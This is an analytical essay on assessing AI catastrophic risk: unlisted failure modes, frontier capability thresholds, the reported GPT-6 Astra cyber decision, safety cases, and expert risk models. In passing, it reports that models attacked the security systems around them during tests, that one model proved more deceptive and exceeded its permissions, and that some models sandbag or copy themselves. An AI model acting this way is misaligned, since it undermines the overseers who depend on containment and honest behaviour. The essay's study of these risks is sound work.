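*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use a model it had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and restored limited access.

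### The risk that is not on the list

Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk as a list of scenarios makes it easy to see what is missing. If scenario *i* has a yearly probability *p*ᵢ and a severity *s*ᵢ, measured here in deaths, the total risk is

*R* = (*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*s*ₖ) + *U*

where *U* is the expected harm from everything that is not on the list. (This formula adds up expected deaths, which Kaplan and Garrick would have considered too crude a summary, but it is enough for this point.)

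Suppose the listed scenarios add up to 2 expected deaths a year, and an unlisted failure has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. Then *U* is 10 and the total is 12. If the developers improve the agent until the listed risk falls by 90 percent, to 0.2, the total falls by only 15 percent, to 10.2.

Developers cannot tell the size of *U* from the list. If one grid had this hidden failure and another did not, the developers could write the same scenarios for both and the agent could pass the same tests on both, so the results would not show which grid they had. A long list may reflect thorough work, or it may mean that the grid has many ways to fail. Asking people to estimate the remainder directly is not much better, since even mechanics gave missing causes too little weight in the experiment with the incomplete fault tree.

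Statistical methods can estimate how many hazards are missing from a list, but they need more data than the list itself. One method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of a population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two teams could apply it by listing hazards separately. If one finds 40, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 different hazards between them, so about 30 are missing.

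This only works if the teams' lists are independent. Engineers with the same training tend to think of the same hazards and miss the same ones, which makes their lists look more complete than they are. If 35 hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would drop to 57, and the teams would conclude that they had missed only two.

Another method, developed by the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses failures that have already happened. If engineers have recorded 500 failures in operation, and 20 of them were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 20/500, or 4 percent. This estimates what the list lacks, but it relies on experience rather than foresight. It also doesn't estimate how many people the next failure will kill.

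### Thresholds that describe a harm

Leading AI companies already rely on this kind of foresight. Their safety frameworks describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that these policies include tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and conditions for halting development or deployment if protections are inadequate.

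OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, from Critical capability, which could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law on frontier AI sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both thresholds are human judgments about how much harm should count, rather than measurements.

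Anthropic and Google DeepMind also describe harms. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. One criterion in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is whether a model would help attackers enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Both companies can measure how a model does on laboratory questions or hacking tasks, but they have to judge whether that performance amounts to "significant" help and how much harm would follow.

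OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. If a danger is severe but nobody knows how to measure it, OpenAI can place it in a research category, as it did with models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests. This is sensible because a threshold without a test would be hard to enforce, but it means the formal safeguards cover the dangers that people understand best. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, promised a continuing search for "unknown-unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

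Developers could instead base thresholds on a measured quantity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity can be calculated for every model, though OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories can hardly compare their values. It also doesn't measure what a model could do to a hospital or a power grid, so someone still has to judge which value is dangerous.

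### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach one of these Critical thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

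On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

Much of the evidence came from tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs code inside web browsers. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

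The conclusion still required judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the experts' tests covered only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to decide that success on those two would extend to other systems. That inference seems reasonable, and an error would have led to unnecessary precautions rather than disaster.

The decision to release Astra is harder to support in this way. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". When OpenAI tested the models with attempts to trick them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one in twelve, so the conclusion depends on other layers of protection, such as separate programs that look for misuse. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model a very hard task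 and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

That is a large improvement. But if OpenAI had run 100 such tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent under the 3/*n* rule, and that limit would apply only to temptations like the ones in the test. OpenAI wrote the test after agents had behaved this way, so Astra's result shows progress on a known problem but provides much less evidence about problems that nobody has seen.

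### Safety cases before training

Companies in other dangerous industries often have to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

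On September 28, 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines cover only training, so satisfying them would not show that the finished model was safe to release.

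Parts of such a case can rest on measurements. Developers can count how often a model cheats in tests, have strong models try to escape the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs), and check how quickly staff respond to alerts. People must then judge whether this evidence is enough. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader each have a veto.

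The guidelines also ask for "residual risk completeness". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines overall but worries about "the enumeration pattern", which apparently means listing risks and answering them one at a time. This is the problem of *U* again. A written dissent can add scenarios to the list, perhaps many if the dissenter is good and comes from another field, but nobody can certify that the list is complete.

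An earlier version of Anthropic's policy was more explicit about which risks a safety case had to cover. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes it as calling for a case that identified "the most immediate and relevant risks" from models with the wrong goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Developers might be able to meet that standard, but it leaves out any risk they failed to identify.

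### Risk models built on expert estimates

Some researchers try to estimate risk in numbers rather than give a general verdict of "safe enough". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. The models divide each attack into steps and include estimates of how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A panel of human experts, and language models playing experts, based these estimates on how well an AI system did in hacking tests. The researchers then combined the estimates in a simulation, repeatedly drawing a value for each quantity to get a range of results.

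The Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler structure in its survey on human-caused epidemics. It asked respondents for one overall probability under each of several conditions, without dividing the event into steps.

When a risk model divides an event into steps, forecasters' disagreements about each step can multiply. Before the laboratory trial with beginners, the median virologist's forecast for people with language models was 2.5 times the median superforecaster's. If a model multiplies four such estimates, and one group's estimate is 2.5 times the other's at every step, the results differ by a factor of about 39 (2.5⁴). If the disagreements at the four steps are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the typical gap is closer to a factor of 6.

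Such a model lets people see where they disagree. Two experts whose totals differ by a factor of 39 may find that most of the gap comes from a single step, and then look for evidence about that step. A bare statement that the risk is "low" doesn't show them which step to examine. But the simulation's range covers only uncertainty about the listed attacks. If attackers use AI in a way that isn't listed, the true risk may be far outside that range.

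### The case for using foresight anyway

Defenders of these methods can accept most of these criticisms. Nobody can wait for evidence of a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent one. A developer who ignores human foresight still has to decide whether to release the model, and will then be relying on someone's unstated impression.

Writing a threshold in advance also makes it harder to explain away a dangerous result later. OpenAI described the Critical level for cybersecurity in 2023, when no model was close to it. When Astra approached that level three years later, the company had a public definition to apply, and it delayed parts of its work as a result.

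A company that sets a risk threshold can also change what happens when a model crosses it. In 2023 OpenAI planned to deploy only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Its 2025 framework allows the release of a model rated Critical if the safeguards are good enough, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that another revision was under way. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but it rolled this back in February 2026, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). Critics could object to these changes because the earlier promises were in writing, which is a reason to make thresholds explicit. But the changes also show how little written thresholds bind the companies that set them.

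Outsiders can challenge a written judgment more effectively if they have access to the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Records can provide evidence about the first of these claims, but the second is a prediction about an attempt that may never have happened. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

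Foresight is also better at showing that a system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. A system that passes a thousand scenarios may still fail in one that nobody tested, but a few clear failures can be enough to stop its release. OpenAI did not need to estimate *U* when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions.

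### Checking foresight on smaller harms

Developers can test people's predictions against minor failures, which happen often enough to provide feedback, unlike catastrophes. Before a limited release, evaluators could write down which minor failures they expect from the grid agent and how often. If engineers then record 60 failures over a year and 45 are of a kind on the list, the evaluators foresaw the kind of failure in three-quarters of cases. But if they expected only five failures, they badly underestimated how often the agent goes wrong, and developers should trust them less about rarer events.

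We can sometimes estimate how often large failures will happen from the record of small ones. In *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) found that the sizes of North American blackouts roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a blackout larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). If ten blackouts in a decade affect more than 100,000 customers, one that affects more than 10 million should happen about once a century if α is 1, and about once in 1,000 years if α is 1.5. A few decades may provide too little data to distinguish between these values, so the estimate is rough, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine the blackout.

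Estimating the risk of large blackouts from records of small ones assumes that both arise in the same way and that the grid stays much the same. Both assumptions are doubtful once an AI agent runs the grid. Human operators in different control rooms make different mistakes at different times, and most of those mistakes stay local, whereas copies of one agent could all make the same mistake in the same minute. Years of small, scattered failures under human control would contain no example of this, and a trial of the agent in a single region could not produce one.

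If people correctly foresee smaller harms, that is therefore evidence that they can foresee events with similar causes that are not much larger than those they have seen, but it cannot show that they would recognize a failure that appears only at full scale. For example, a test with ten agents could have gone well many times without revealing what a far larger group would do together in the Hugging Face incident.
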